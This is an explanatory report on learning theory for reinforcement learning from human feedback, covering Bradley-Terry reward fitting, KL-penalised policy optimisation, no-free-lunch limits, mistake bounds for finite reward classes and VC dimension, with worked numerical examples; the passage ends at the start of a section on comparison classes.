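# Which assumptions about rewards let learning from human feedback generalise: linear rewards and VC dimension

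## Learning a reward from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, today usually a language model, on people's judgements of its output. Typically a person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers fit a scoring function to many such choices and then train the system to give answers that score well. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to problems whose goal is hard to write down. Comparisons suit such problems because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Lambert describes RLHF as now one component of "post-training", the work developers do on a language model after it has learned to predict text.

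People can judge only a tiny share of the answers a language model could give, so the system has to generalise to the rest. Theorists of RLHF study which assumptions make this possible. The most common assumption is that the reward, a score for each answer, is linear in known features of the answer. This can be compared with finite VC dimension, the condition under which a limited number of examples is enough to learn a class of yes/no rules. Both conditions apply to the same set-up, which one example can introduce.

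### From a choice to a policy

Liu and colleagues take their example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on the output of 21 language models. The prompt, or input to the model, is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One response, from an older model, is "Jacob Zuma". The other, from GPT-4, is that Cyril Ramaphosa was president at the time of the model's last update, with a suggestion to check a recent source. The person preferred the GPT-4 response. Theory papers usually call the prompt a state or context and the response an action.

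RLHF normally starts with a model that can already answer questions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, contractors first wrote good answers and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The resulting model serves as the reference policy. A policy is a rule for choosing responses; for a language model, it is the probability of each possible response to each prompt. RLHF then proceeds in three steps.

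The developers begin by collecting comparisons. The InstructGPT team used about 40 contractors and about 33,000 prompts, and each contractor ranked between 4 and 9 responses at a time. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. In an earlier version of the method, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people picked only the best of four responses.

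Next they fit a reward model, a function $r(x,y)$ that gives each prompt $x$ and response $y$ a number. In practice this is a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number in place of text. To connect the numbers with people's choices, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

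The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal rewards, a person prefers either one with probability 0.50. A difference of 1 gives the better response a probability of 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives it 0.95. So if the Ramaphosa response has a reward 1 higher than the Zuma response, about 27 people in 100 will still pick the Zuma response, and the model treats their choices as noise.

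The fit is by maximum likelihood: among the reward functions under consideration, take the one that makes the recorded choices most probable. This amounts to minimising the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the response that the person preferred and $y_l$ the other one. For the South African example, a reward model that scores the two responses equally incurs a loss of 0.69. Putting Ramaphosa ahead by 1 brings the loss down to 0.31, and by 3 to 0.05, while putting Zuma ahead by 3 raises it to 3.05. Confident mistakes therefore dominate the total. If 100 people judged this same pair and 73 chose Ramaphosa, the loss would be lowest at a difference of $\log(73/27)$, which is almost exactly 1.

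The last step trains the policy to earn a high reward without straying far from where it started. The standard objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the new policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy, and KL the Kullback-Leibler divergence: the average, over the new policy's own responses, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It is zero when the policies agree and grows as they separate, and $\beta$ sets the price of separation. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the main reason for the penalty, which is to keep the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate. They also state the exact solution:

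$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference policy gave only our two responses, each half the time, and the reward model put Ramaphosa ahead by 1. With $\beta = 1$ the best policy gives the Ramaphosa response 73% of the time, with $\beta = 0.5$ it does so 88% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$ almost always. For a real language model nobody can sum over all responses, so developers approximate the solution by sampling responses, scoring them and adjusting the model in small steps. (The method that gives *Direct Preference Optimization* its title skips the separate reward model: it rewrites the reward in terms of the policy and fits the policy to the comparisons directly. The Bradley-Terry assumption stays in place.)

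### Rankings, and the limits of one number

Bradley-Terry covers pairs. Its extension to rankings, the Plackett-Luce model, treats a ranking as a series of choices: a person picks the best of all $K$ responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on, each time with probability proportional to $e^{r}$. Writing $y_{(1)}, \dots, y_{(K)}$ for the responses from best to worst,

$$P(\text{ranking} \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,y_{(k)})}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_{(j)})}}.$$

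Three responses with rewards 3, 1 and 0 are ranked in that order with probability $0.84 \times 0.73$, or about 0.62. With two responses, the ranking formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. The InstructGPT team instead split each ranking into pairs and applied the pairwise loss. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows that for linear rewards both procedures converge to the true reward, though the full ranking formula makes better use of large samples.

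Either formula makes a fairly strong assumption about people. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that it allows only preferences that can be expressed by giving each response a single number, and these are always transitive. If most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, no rewards fit. The basic version also assumes that all judges share one set of rewards, whereas Liu and colleagues stress that real annotators differ in expertise, attention and values. Theorists mostly accept these assumptions and work out their consequences.

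### What comparisons leave open

Even unlimited comparisons do not settle the reward completely. Take any function $f(x)$ of the prompt alone and add it to the reward, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$. For two responses to the same prompt,

$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) + f(x) - r(x,y_2) - f(x) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

The choice probabilities depend only on this difference, so they do not change. Rewards of 0 and 1 for Zuma and Ramaphosa give the same choice probabilities as rewards of 100 and 101. Comparing answers to the same prompt therefore cannot show whether a good answer about South Africa is worth more than a good answer about cooking.

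This does no harm when training a policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt have the same optimal policy under the KL penalty. The added term multiplies the weight of every response to that prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. Developers fix the constant by convention. For example, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that the contractors' demonstrations scored 0 on average.

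Multiplying the reward, however, does change the predictions. Doubling every reward turns a difference of 1 into 2, which raises the predicted probability from 73% to 88%. Under Bradley-Terry, the amount of disagreement among judges therefore gives information about the size of reward differences, as well as their direction.

### Terms for stating a guarantee

The reward class $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions that the learner treats as possible. It might contain all linear functions of some list of features, or every function that a certain neural network can compute. Realisability is the assumption that the true reward $r^\star$, the one behind people's choices, belongs to the class, so $r^\star \in \mathcal{R}$. Otherwise, the class is misspecified. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) assumes realisability, as do many papers in this area. It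 also enlarges the class to include each reward plus a constant, since adding a constant to a reward does not affect comparisons.

Sample complexity is the number of examples that a learner needs in order to bring its error below a chosen level $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. In RLHF the examples that cost money are human comparisons, so these are the ones to count. (Usage varies here. Wang and colleagues reserve "sample complexity" for the system's interactions with its environment and speak of "query complexity" for the number of questions to people.)

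Suboptimality measures how much true reward a policy gives up. With $\pi^\star$ for the policy that always gives the response with the highest true reward, and $\hat\pi$ for the learned one, Zhu and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\, r^\star(x,\pi^\star(x)) - r^\star(x,\hat\pi(x)) \,\big],$$

an average over prompts. Added constants cancel here too. If Ramaphosa is truly better by 1 and a policy gives the Zuma response 27% of the time, its suboptimality at that prompt is 0.27. That is the policy which the penalised objective produced above at $\beta = 1$, from a reward model with no error at all, so some suboptimality can be the price of the penalty and no fault of the learning.

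### Three senses of "generalise"

The definition of sample complexity does not specify what "error" means, and papers define it differently depending on whether the learner aims to predict new comparisons, recover the reward itself, or choose good responses. The rest of this report distinguishes these aims because an assumption that suffices for one can be too weak for another.

The most modest aim is to predict which response people will prefer in new comparisons from the same source as the old ones, with the same kinds of prompt and the same models writing the responses. Ouyang and colleagues ran a slightly harder version of this test. They divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups at a time, and checked the predictions on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the labelers left out, against 72.4% for those who had supplied the training data. Chance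 accuracy is 50%, and labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. If all labelers shared the same choice probabilities, that rate of agreement would cap any predictor's accuracy somewhere between about 73% and 84%, depending on how many of the pairs were close calls. The reward models therefore generalised rather well to new labelers, but the experiment did not test them on responses from a new source.

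Recovering the reward is a stricter goal, which requires the learned numbers to match the true ones, up to the constants that comparisons cannot reveal. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) uses a weaker standard. It calls a model of preference identifiable if unlimited comparisons would be enough to infer a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. Noise in the judges' choices helps. Wang and colleagues prove that if judges always pick the better option, the optimal policy can remain undetermined however many questions they answer, because their choices reveal only the order of the options. Order is enough for picking the best of several known responses, but a decision between a safe outcome and a gamble depends on how much better one outcome is than another.

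RLHF aims to choose good responses, and suboptimality measures how far it falls short. Recovering the true reward exactly would be enough to choose the best response. Approximate recovery is enough to choose a nearly optimal one, provided the learned reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward for every response. The response with the highest learned reward then has a true reward at most $2\varepsilon$ below the best, because the learned reward can underestimate the best response by at most $\varepsilon$ and overestimate the chosen one by at most $\varepsilon$. But recovery isn't necessary, since a reward model that multiplied every true reward by ten would get the sizes wrong and still give the best response the highest score.

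Accurate prediction does not give the same protection. Suppose the reference policy gives 1,000 different responses to a prompt, all equally often, and a reward model orders 999 of them correctly but puts the worst one at the top. Two responses drawn at random include the misjudged one about once in 500 comparisons, so the reward model orders at least 99.8% of pairs correctly. But a policy that always gives the highest-scoring response will give the worst one every time. Real reward models need not fail this badly, and the KL penalty is there partly to limit such failures. Still, Liu and colleagues describe the same mechanism more generally, explaining that training against the reward model changes which responses the policy gives, and that the new ones may have been rare or absent in the comparison data.

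## Why the set of possible rewards must be restricted

A reward model is useful for responses that nobody has compared only if people's judgements of other responses provide information about the uncompared ones. Without any assumption about which rewards are possible, the judgements provide no such information. Learning theorists call results of this kind no-free-lunch theorems.

### A thousand responses, a hundred of them compared

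Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses, of which 100 appear in the comparisons. The argument assumes that the learner has only finitely many comparisons, that most responses (here 900) appear in none of them, and that every ranking of the 1,000 responses is possible and equally likely.

If A and B are two of the 900 unseen responses, every ranking that puts A above B can be paired with one that swaps the two and leaves everything else in place. Neither A nor B occurs in the data, so the recorded choices are equally probable under both rankings and the learner cannot tell which is true. It makes the same prediction in either case, which is right for one ranking and wrong for the other. Averaged over all rankings, any learner therefore gets the order of A and B wrong half the time. Repeating the comparisons of the 100 seen responses or hiring better judges does not help.

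The 1,000 responses form 499,500 pairs. In 404,550 of them, or 81%, both responses are unseen, and the learner can only guess. It gets about half of these wrong, which is about 40% of all pairs. Another 18% of pairs combine a seen response with an unseen one. The learner can beat chance on these, since a response near the top of the 100 seen ones probably beats most of the unseen ones. But even a learner that knows the order of the seen responses perfectly will get about a quarter of these pairs wrong. The remaining 1% of pairs consist of two seen responses. Even with no errors on those, the lowest achievable error rate over all pairs is about 45%.

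The learner can still fail if we drop the unrealistic assumption that all rankings are equally likely. If its error averages 45% over all rankings, its error is 45% or more on at least one of them. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) gives the general result for yes/no predictions, which is that every learner fails on some tasks where other learners succeed. Those other learners may succeed only by luck, as a program that always outputs the same ranking does when that ranking happens to be true. Learning is therefore still possible, but no single method works for every reward.

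With language, the unseen share is far larger than 90%. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models build text from, allows about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but if only two continuations made sense at each step, there would still be $2^{100}$ sensible responses, about $10^{30}$. The InstructGPT contractors ranked fewer than 300,000 responses in total. Even the correct answers are too many to list. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, point out that complete solutions to one olympiad problem differ in approach, wording, spacing and punctuation. As the seen share shrinks towards zero, the minimum average error rises towards 50%.

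Most of these texts are near-copies of each other, and moving a comma rarely makes an answer better or worse. A learner that relies on this is making an assumption about the reward, one that already rules out most of the rankings.

### Can a learner do without a restriction?

The premise that most responses are unseen can fail if users keep asking the same few questions. Developers can then collect comparisons for each question and have the policy give the best response that people have judged. In the example above, the best of the 100 compared responses is on average about the tenth best of the 1,000, which is pretty good for a method that assumes nothing about the reward. But the method needs comparisons for every prompt. The "missing mass" is the probability that the next prompt is not in the data. If it is 30%, and any ranking is possible on the new prompts, the error on pairs averages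 at least 15%. The method therefore requires prompts to repeat, which restricts the data instead of the rewards.

A Bayesian learner needs no hard limit on the rewards. It can give every ranking some prior probability and update on the comparisons. If the prior is uniform over rankings, the swap argument applies in full, and a learner with data on 100 responses predicts the order of the other 900 no better than chance. To learn anything about those 900, it needs a prior that favours some rankings, such as those that place similar responses close together. Averaged over all rankings, the error on unseen pairs is one half for any learner, so a learner that beats chance on some rankings must do worse than chance on others.

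The swap argument applies to neural networks too, even though their developers rarely write down a class of rewards, because it covers every procedure that turns data into predictions, including gradient descent on a large network. If such a procedure predicts well on unseen responses, the true reward must be among those that the procedure tends to find. This is still a restriction on the possible rewards, though it is much harder to state than an explicit class. *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Chaudhry and Ren's notes on a lecture by the theorist Sham Kakade, lists "complexity measures" that control generalisation in different settings. Its entry for deep learning is that the algorithm also determines the complexity control.

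### Where a restriction can sit

Theorists have put structure in four places:

- the reward, for instance by assuming that it is linear in known features or belongs to a finite list;
- the policy, by competing only with the best policy in a given class, or by assuming that the person who supplies examples follows a policy in that class;
- the human's noise, by fixing how choices depend on rewards, as Bradley-Terry does;
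- the data distribution, by assuming that prompts repeat or that the comparisons represent the responses the new policy will give.

Most guarantees need assumptions in more than one of these places. Restricting the reward achieves little if nothing connects the reward with what people choose. Suppose a person picks the Ramaphosa response 73% of the time. They may value it 1 unit more than the alternative and choose as Bradley-Terry predicts, or they may value it 1 unit less and systematically choose against their own values. Both accounts fit every possible set of comparisons equally well, but they lead to opposite policies.

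*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that without assumptions about how rational people are, attempts to optimise their reward function are essentially futile. Preferring simple explanations does not solve this problem. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a similar result for an agent that observes a reward signal directly. In its example, a robot receives a high reward for standing in the shower. The reward may be real, or the shower may have corrupted the signal. If any kind of corruption is possible, the robot cannot tell which, and baking cakes instead does not help because the reward for that may be corrupted too.

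Assumptions about noise can also add information. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an observer who watches another agent learn to act well. If the observer knows only that the agent's average shortfall goes to zero, the observer can learn the preferred action in each situation but nothing general about how the remaining actions compare. If the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, a rule called Boltzmann rationality, the observer can estimate the rewards themselves, with an error that depends on how often each situation came up. Bradley-Terry is this rule with two options. The paper acknowledges that real people don't satisfy the rule, since following it perfectly would require knowing every value exactly.

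### A class of rewards or a class of demonstrators

Joshi and colleagues compare restricting the reward with restricting the person's behaviour. Their learner receives demonstrations instead of comparisons, with one demonstrator's response for each training prompt, much as InstructGPT's contractors first wrote good answers. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for any other, and the learner must respond correctly to new prompts. The reward class assumption is that the true reward belongs to a known class $\mathcal{R}$, while the demonstrator may behave in any way. The demonstrator class assumption is that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known class $\Pi$, while the reward may be anything.

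If the demonstrator is always correct, assuming a small reward class is weaker than assuming a small class of demonstrators. Any class of demonstrators yields a reward class no larger than itself if, for each demonstrator, we count as correct every response that demonstrator might give. But a small reward class can allow a very large number of demonstrators. With ten correct responses to each of 100 prompts, there are $10^{100}$ ways to choose one correct response per prompt, and a single reward allows all of them. Similarly, a short rule may determine whether a proof is valid even though no short rule predicts how a particular mathematician will write one.

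The choice between these assumptions affects which methods work. Developers usually fit demonstrations by maximum likelihood. Joshi and colleagues show that this works well when the demonstrator class is small but can fail even with only two candidate rewards. Suppose there is one prompt, the true reward accepts 101 responses, and a rival reward accepts 100, with only one response in common. The demonstrator always gives the shared response. If the learner assumes that demonstrators choose evenly among correct responses, each demonstration has probability 1/100 under the rival reward and 1/101 under the true one. The learner therefore picks the rival however many demonstrations it sees, and its policy gives a wrong response 99 times in 100.

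Their own method gives every reward in the class a weight of 1 and then processes the demonstrations in order:

1. For the next prompt, choose the response that counts as correct under the largest total weight of rewards.
2. Look at the demonstration, and set to zero the weight of every reward under which it would be wrong.
3. Double the weight of every reward under which the demonstration is right but the learner's own response was wrong.

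The total weight never grows. The learner chose the response with the most weight behind it, so the weight that step 3 adds is at most the weight that step 2 removes. But the weight of the true reward doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After $M$ mistakes it is $2^M$, which cannot exceed the starting total $|\mathcal{R}|$, so

$$M \le \log_2 |\mathcal{R}|.$$

With a million candidate rewards, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, even though nobody tells it when it has made one. A learner that simply follows the majority vote of the rewards not yet ruled out can make nearly 500,000.

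If the demonstrator is always correct, about $\log|\mathcal{R}|/\varepsilon$ demonstrations are enough to bring the learner's error below $\varepsilon$. For an arbitrary demonstrator, about $\log|\mathcal{R}|/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations are enough to bring the learner within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's average reward. Neither number depends on how many responses are possible, so a small reward class removes the difficulty that $10^{30}$ unseen responses seemed to pose. The difficulty returns when the class allows every possible reward. For example, if there are 900 prompts with two responses each, and $\mathcal{R}$ contains every way of marking one response per prompt as correct, then $|\mathcal{R}| = 2^{900}$ and the bound does not rule out a mistake on every prompt.

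The same proof shows that a prior also acts as a restriction. Suppose the rewards start with unequal weights that sum to 1. If the true reward starts with weight $p$, the learner makes at most $\log_2(1/p)$ mistakes. This bound is 20 or less only if $p$ is at least $2^{-20}$, and at most $2^{20}$ rewards (about a million) can start with that much weight, however large the full class is.

These results apply to finite classes, which can still be very large. Joshi and colleagues suggest reading $\log|\mathcal{R}|$ as a parameter count, since a model with $N$ 32-bit parameters can represent at most $2^{32N}$ rewards. With a billion parameters, their bound requires trillions of demonstrations to guarantee an error of 0.1. The number of possible rewards therefore can't by itself explain why models of that size learn from the data they get.

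Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, keep the finite reward class but let the policy return $k$ responses and count only the best one. For arbitrary demonstrators, the number of demonstrations needed scales with the target accuracy $\varepsilon$ as $1/\varepsilon^2$ for one response and $1/\varepsilon$ for two or more. To explain the difference, they consider one prompt with two responses, only one of them correct, and a demonstrator who gives the correct one with probability $1/2 + 2\varepsilon$, which is 52% at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. At that accuracy, a policy that can return only one response needs on the order of 10,000 demonstrations to detect which one the demonstrator favours, while a policy that can return both needs none.

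A larger $k$ also reduces the dependence on class size from $\log|\mathcal{R}|$ to $\log|\mathcal{R}|/\log k$. This gain can disappear if a single policy must do well under every reward in the class, though the improvement to $1/\varepsilon$ remains. The bounds do not count the work of picking the best of the $k$ responses.

### Restricting the policy

It might seem simpler to leave the reward alone and restrict the policies. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, studies how far this goes for agents that learn by trial and error. The thesis cites a no-free-lunch theorem for reinforcement learning: there are policy classes $\Pi$ for which finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one takes at least on the order of

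$$\frac{\min\{A^H,\; |\Pi|,\; |\mathcal{X}|A\}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. Here $A$ is the number of actions at each step, $H$ the number of steps, and $|\mathcal{X}|$ the number of states. The bound holds even for a learner that may test any action in any state it likes. It is also nearly tight, because each term corresponds to a crude strategy: try random action sequences, test each policy separately, or learn about every state.

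Thirty successive two-way choices lead to about a billion end points. In the worst case, only one of them carries a reward, and each attempt rules out only one end point. Prediction from labelled examples is much easier, which Chaudhry and Ren attribute to data reuse. The same examples can test every hypothesis, so $|\mathcal{F}|$ hypotheses need only about $\log|\mathcal{F}|/\varepsilon^2$ examples. For a million hypotheses the logarithm is about 14, whereas a million policies can contribute a factor of a million to the bound above.

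Li describes two ways round the bound. The more common is to assume realisability, either for the value function or for the model of the environment. Li's own approach restricts only the policies, and measures a policy class by its "spanning capacity", the largest number of state-action pairs that its policies can reach at any one step of a deterministic environment. Some large classes have a small spanning capacity. For example, with 30 steps and 1,000 states per step, there are 30,000 policies that take action 1 in a single state and action 0 everywhere else, but their spanning capacity is only 31. Spanning capacity governs the sample complexity for a learner that can test any state and action. Li proves that a small spanning capacity is not enough to keep sample complexity low for a learner that must start each attempt from the beginning.

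RLHF for language models avoids part of this difficulty. Adding a token to a text has a known result, so only the reward has to be learned, and one can treat a whole response as a single action. But a rare good response is still hard to find. If one response in a billion is good and the rest are equally bad, comparisons among the bad ones have random outcomes, which give no information about which response is good.

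### When the feedback cannot separate the candidates

Restricting the set of possible rewards is necessary, but learning can still fail if the feedback does not distinguish the rewards that remain. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three possible responses, numbered 1 to 3. Under all but one of the candidate rewards, response 1 is correct for every prompt, together with either 2 or 3 depending on the prompt. Under the remaining candidate, 2 and 3 are always correct and 1 never is. A learner that sees the full set of correct responses to one prompt can answer every later prompt correctly by always giving 1 if the set includes it, and always giving 2 otherwise. But if a demonstrator shows only 2s and 3s, the learner cannot tell whether 1 is correct, and if it avoids 1, it has to guess between 2 and 3 on every new prompt,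 no matter how many demonstrations it has seen.

Their general result explains the example. A response that is correct under several candidate rewards is a valid demonstration for all of them, so the learner may have to satisfy them all at once. If no prompt has more than $\ell$ correct responses, a class is learnable from demonstrations exactly when the learner could learn, from full sets of correct responses, what any $\ell+1$ or fewer of its rewards have in common. Without a fixed limit $\ell$, no dimension defined only by finite parts of the class can characterise which classes are learnable. This matters for language, where the number of correct responses has no obvious limit. Finite reward classes avoid this problem because the $\log|\mathcal{R}|$ bound holds for any number of correct responses.

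Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026), in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, find that results depend on feedback in a similar way when prompts arrive one at a time and no candidate has to fit the data perfectly. Depending on which of three kinds of feedback the learner gets, its excess mistakes can stay constant, grow more slowly than the number of prompts, or grow in proportion to it.

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019), a post on the Alignment Forum, gives an extreme example. An agent has two actions. One always leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, and there are two hypotheses about which action leads to which state. The agent knows the reward of each state and can undo any choice at the next step. But it can never learn which action is better, because the two states look identical to it. Averaged over the two hypotheses,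 every policy earns 1/2 per step, while an agent that knew the true hypothesis would earn 1.

The agent in this example doesn't know what its actions do, and none of its observations help it find out. The reward function is known from the start, so the example doesn't support the claim that rewards must be restricted. It does show that even a class of two can be too large when the feedback carries no information. Kosoy restores learning by requiring that some experiment, possibly at some sacrifice, can estimate the reward. A robot that must sort gold and silver balls by weight may not know which metal is heavier, but it can find out by weighing a ball. RLHF has the same problem when two pieces of code differ only in an error that the judges cannot see. The judges will choose between them at random, and more comparisons will not expose the error, though running the code might.

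## Finite VC dimension, for classifiers and for comparisons

The mistake bound $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$ doesn't help with linear rewards, because a weight can be any real number, which makes the class infinite. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a way round this problem for yes/no functions. Their measure, the VC dimension, depends on how many different sets of answers the functions in a class can give to a limited number of questions, rather than on how many functions there are. "Is the first response better than the second?" is a yes/no question, so the measure also applies to human comparisons.

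### Shattering

A threshold rule on the number line answers yes to every number from some threshold $t$ upwards and no to every number below it. The class of these rules can give the single point 3 either label, since a low threshold gives yes and a high one gives no. The two points 3 and 7 have four possible labellings, but the class can produce only three, since no threshold gives yes to 3 and no to 7.

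A class of functions shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them yes or no, some function in the class gives those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, and it is infinite if the class shatters sets of every size. Thresholds have VC dimension 1. Rules that answer yes inside an interval and no outside it have VC dimension 2. They can label two points in all four ways, but they can't label three points yes, no, yes in order, because any interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one. One shattered set of $d$ points is enough to prove that the dimension is at least $d$, but proving that it is at most $d$ requires showing that the class shatters no set of $d+1$ points.

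The VC dimension of a class can differ from its number of parameters (lecture notes *Introduction to Machine Learning*, 2009), although the two are equal for thresholds, which have one parameter, and intervals, which have two. The rules "yes if $\sin(\omega x) > 0$" have a single parameter $\omega$, but their VC dimension is infinite because, for any $n$, we can produce every labelling of the points $1/10, 1/100, \dots, 1/10^n$ by choosing $\omega$. A finite class $\mathcal{C}$ has VC dimension at most $\log_2|\mathcal{C}|$, since it takes $2^d$ different functions to label $d$ points in every way.

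### Why the dimension must be finite, and why that is enough

*The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) gives the standard definition of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. The examples are drawn independently from an unknown distribution, an unknown member of the class labels them, and error is the share of wrong answers on new examples from the same distribution. A class is learnable if, for each $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, some finite number of examples is enough to get error at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The same number must work for every member of the class and every distribution, so the guarantee is called distribution-free. A class is learnable in this sense if and only if its VC dimension is finite, a result that *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) calls the fundamental theorem of statistical learning.

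To see why a finite dimension is enough, count labellings. Sauer's lemma states that a class of VC dimension $d$ can label $m$ points in at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{m}{i} \;\le\; \left(\frac{em}{d}\right)^{d}$$

ways, where the right-hand form needs $m \ge d$. Intervals reach this limit exactly. On 20 points they produce 211 labellings, out of more than a million conceivable ones. The number of conceivable labellings doubles with each new point, while the number the class can produce grows only like a power of $m$.

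Now suppose that the learner picks any rule that fits all $m$ training examples. The danger is a rule that fits them all by luck and has a true error above $\varepsilon$. Imagine a second batch of $m$ examples. A bad rule will probably make at least $\varepsilon m/2$ mistakes there, although it made none on the first batch. But we could have mixed the two batches and divided them at random, and the chance that $k$ mistakes all fall into the second half is at most $2^{-k}$. On the $2m$ examples together, the infinite class behaves like a finite one with at most $(2em/d)^d$ members. Adding up the chances over all of them gives, for $m \ge 8/\varepsilon$,

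$$P(\text{some bad rule fits all } m \text{ examples}) \;\le\; 2\left(\frac{2em}{d}\right)^{d} 2^{-\varepsilon m/2}.$$

The last factor shrinks exponentially and eventually beats the power of $m$, so enough examples make the probability as small as we like.

For the opposite direction, *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) sets out the usual construction. For example, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, suppose a class of VC dimension 10 shatters a set of ten points, one of which comes up 80% of the time while the other nine share the remaining 20% equally. In 22 examples the nine rare points come up 4.4 times on average, so on average more than half of them never appear. Because the class shatters the set, the swap argument about unseen responses applies to these points too. If the true labels are random, the learner gets half of the unseen points wrong on average, and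 its average error is still about 5%. A class of infinite VC dimension shatters sets of every size, so for any fixed number of examples, some shattered set is large enough to keep the average error this high.

Finite VC dimension is necessary in the sense that, without it, no fixed number of examples is enough for every distribution. We chose the distribution to suit the number of examples. On an easier distribution, such as one where a few prompts keep recurring, a learner can succeed even with a class of infinite VC dimension.

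### How many examples

If some member of the class fits perfectly, the required number of examples is of the order of

$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$ this is about 260. Lower bounds of this form date from 1989, but nobody had an algorithm that matched them for every class until Hanneke's paper. His algorithm trains many rules on overlapping parts of the data, each consistent with its part, and takes a majority vote. A learner that picks an arbitrary rule consistent with the data has the weaker guarantee $(d\log(1/\varepsilon) + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$, here about 660.

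These figures leave out constant factors, which can be large. With its constants included, the inequality above requires about 4,750 examples to guarantee 5% error with 95% probability. The lower bound that Hanneke quotes for any algorithm, $\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$, is only 57. So 260 is a rough scale, useful mainly for showing how the number of examples needed changes with $d$ or $\varepsilon$.

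If no member fits perfectly, the aim has to change. The learner now tries to come within $\varepsilon$ of the error of the best member, and the number of examples becomes of the order of

$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

or about 5,200 with the same values. Choosing the member with the fewest mistakes on the data achieves this rate, as Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, note in their account of earlier work. The square comes from noise. One wrong answer eliminates a rule when a perfect rule exists, but when even the best rule makes mistakes, the learner has to compare error rates, and telling a rate of 30% from one of 35% takes many more examples.

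Human comparisons belong to the second case. Under Bradley-Terry, people sometimes choose the worse response, so even the true reward fails to predict every choice. Judges who never err would bring back the faster rate if the true reward lies in the class, but they may not if it lies outside. Ben-David and colleagues study labels that follow a fixed rule without noise, where the rule may lie outside the class. The number of examples needed depends on the diameter $K$ of the class, the largest number of inputs on which two of its members disagree. If $K$ is finite, the number grows like $1/\varepsilon$, multiplied by a factor of about $K^{1/3}d^{2/3}$ in the worst case. If $K$ is infinite, it grows at least like $1/\varepsilon^2$, as it does with noise. When features vary continuously, two linear rewards with different weights generally disagree on infinitely many pairs, so even judges who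 never err do not bring back the faster rate for linear rewards when the class is misspecified.

All these rates assume independent examples. Comparisons taken from a single ranking, as in InstructGPT, share a prompt and a handful of responses, so they provide less information than the same number of independent comparisons.

### From a reward class to a comparison class

Every reward function $r$ gives a yes/no function on pairs:

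$$h_r(x, y_1, y_2) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r(x,y_1) > r(x,y_2),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

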